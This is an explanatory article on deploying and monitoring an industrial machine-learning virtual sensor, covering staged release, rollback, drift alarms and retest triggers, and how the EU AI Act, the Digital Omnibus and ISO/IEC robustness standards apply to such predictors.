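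Staged release can show how people respond to the estimates and whether errors build up through the controller. In the Thai clinics, the extra work caused by refused images became clear only when nurses used the program with patients. To measure the benefit, the plant can switch the model on for some periods and off for others, in random order, and compare the amount of off-specification product. Each period has to be long enough for the effects of the previous one to fade.

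Operators need to be able to switch back from the model to the fallback at every stage. Pandey has seen teams discover during an incident that their "instant rollback" took 40 minutes and three approvals. In the earlier example of a stuck estimate, the concentration rose by 0.1 points an hour, so a 40-minute delay would do little harm, but in a reactor that can overheat within minutes it could be dangerous. The engineers should rehearse the switch during normal operation and time it. They also have to keep the fallback working, which here means continuing to take the regular laboratory samples.

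### Monitoring and retesting

After release, the engineers monitor the inputs, the coverage and the model's errors against laboratory results. They can detect missing or frozen readings within minutes and a fall in coverage within hours. To detect a change in the relation between the readings and the concentration, they have to wait for laboratory results.

Suppose the model's errors normally average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The average of 36 independent errors, collected over six days, has a standard deviation of 0.05 points. The engineers set an alarm for averages more than 0.15 points from zero. If a change of feed makes every estimate 0.2 points too high, the next full six-day average has about an 84 per cent chance of triggering the alarm. Averaging fewer errors would detect a large shift sooner, but would give more false alarms or miss more small shifts.

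Laboratory sampling has to continue at fixed times, not only after an alarm, or the engineers will never find the upsets that the model missed.

Pandey advises teams to set the alarm thresholds and name a person responsible before release. They should decide at the same time which events require a new test:

- After retraining, the engineers repeat the held-out and fault tests.
- After replacing or moving a sensor, they test faults on that channel and on any channels that could compensate for it.
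- After a change to the software that fills gaps or scales readings, they replay the recorded faults.
- Before a new product or type of catalyst, they return the model to shadow mode.
- If the error or coverage crosses its limit, the operators use the fallback until the engineers have found the cause.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

In the European Union, some industrial predictors will also have to meet legal requirements under the AI Act, which places the heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 15 of the Act, as given on the European Commission's page *Article 15*, requires these systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Their instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors,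 faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Backup and fail-safe plans can help with this.

Article 15 doesn't set a minimum score, prescribe a list of faults or define "appropriate". A single minimum would make little sense for both a gas alarm and a lift door, but without one, providers have to justify their own limits. For example, a supplier subject to these rules that used plain accuracy would have to defend it as a relevant measure when 95 per cent of samples are good. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

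### Which industrial predictors count as high-risk

A predictor built into a regulated product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product must undergo a conformity assessment by an outside body. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component. The definition now covers systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and systems whose failure would endanger them. A system used solely for optimisation, convenience or quality control counts only if its failure would endanger health and safety.

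The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give industrial examples of safety components, including a system that monitors gas concentrations and triggers a shutdown, and one that predicts runaway pressure and starts protective measures. Detecting wear can also be a safety function if the worn part could hurt somebody. A bearing monitor might therefore qualify in a lift but not in a pump whose failure only stops production. The draft counts drift, late outputs and missed detections as malfunctions, but it requires the danger to be more than theoretical, and fault tests can provide evidence of whether it is.

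The virtual sensor would probably not qualify as a safety component if a wrong estimate could only spoil product. But if a controller used the estimate to heat a pressure vessel, and an error could burst the vessel, the system could be one even though its purpose was product quality.

Safety components used to manage the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity are high-risk under a separate rule, according to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*.

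As of early December 2026, the duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late.

| Use of the predictor | Source of the requirements | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component in water, gas, heating or electricity supply | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk safety component of a lift, pressure equipment or equipment for explosive atmospheres | AI Act | 2 August 2028 |
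| High-risk safety component of machinery | Machinery Regulation, after amendment | By 2 August 2028 |

The new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). A system already on the market before its date is exempt until its design changes significantly, so developers of such systems should include a change in legal position among their reasons to retest.

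Under the Digital Omnibus, high-risk AI systems in machines will also no longer have to meet Article 15 directly. The Commission has to add corresponding requirements to the EU Machinery Regulation instead. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a manufacturer will then, in principle, need one conformity assessment for the whole machine, without a separate one for its AI component. The Commission's draft guidelines predate this change, so they still describe the old rules for machinery. Vehicles also follow their own product legislation, and the Commission has to incorporate the AI Act's requirements into it over time.

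Providers of high-risk systems covered directly by the AI Act may test them in real conditions before putting them on the market if they follow a testing plan. For machinery and vehicles, each member state may decide whether to allow such tests. The Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring plans, with an optional template for providers, by 2 September 2027, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes.

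### Technical standards

Harmonised standards are meant to turn the AI Act's general wording into procedures engineers can follow. If a provider follows one, its system is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By late October 2026, they had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month. A standard on accuracy is at an early stage. *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the German standards body DIN, lists 4 August 2026 as the project's start date. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the planned standard as not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to set an error limit for a chemical plant.

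The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report (ISO, 2021), gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 3, on statistical methods, had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026. It describes how to select, apply and manage these methods rather than setting a pass mark.

Part 2, from ISO (2023), covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof instead of a sample of test cases. They suit the strict definition of robustness, which allows no exceptions within the stated range of changes. The calculation is simple for a linear model. Suppose the flow meter on channel 9 can only show values from 30 to 50 cubic metres an hour, the true flow stays in that range and the weight is 0.1 percentage points per cubic metre. A wrong reading can then shift the estimate by at most 2 points. For a neural network, software has to search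 for such a bound. The software may prove that the estimate stays within the tolerance, find a counterexample or reach no conclusion. A proof covers only the range of readings the engineers specify, and they still have to decide how large a shift the plant can accept.
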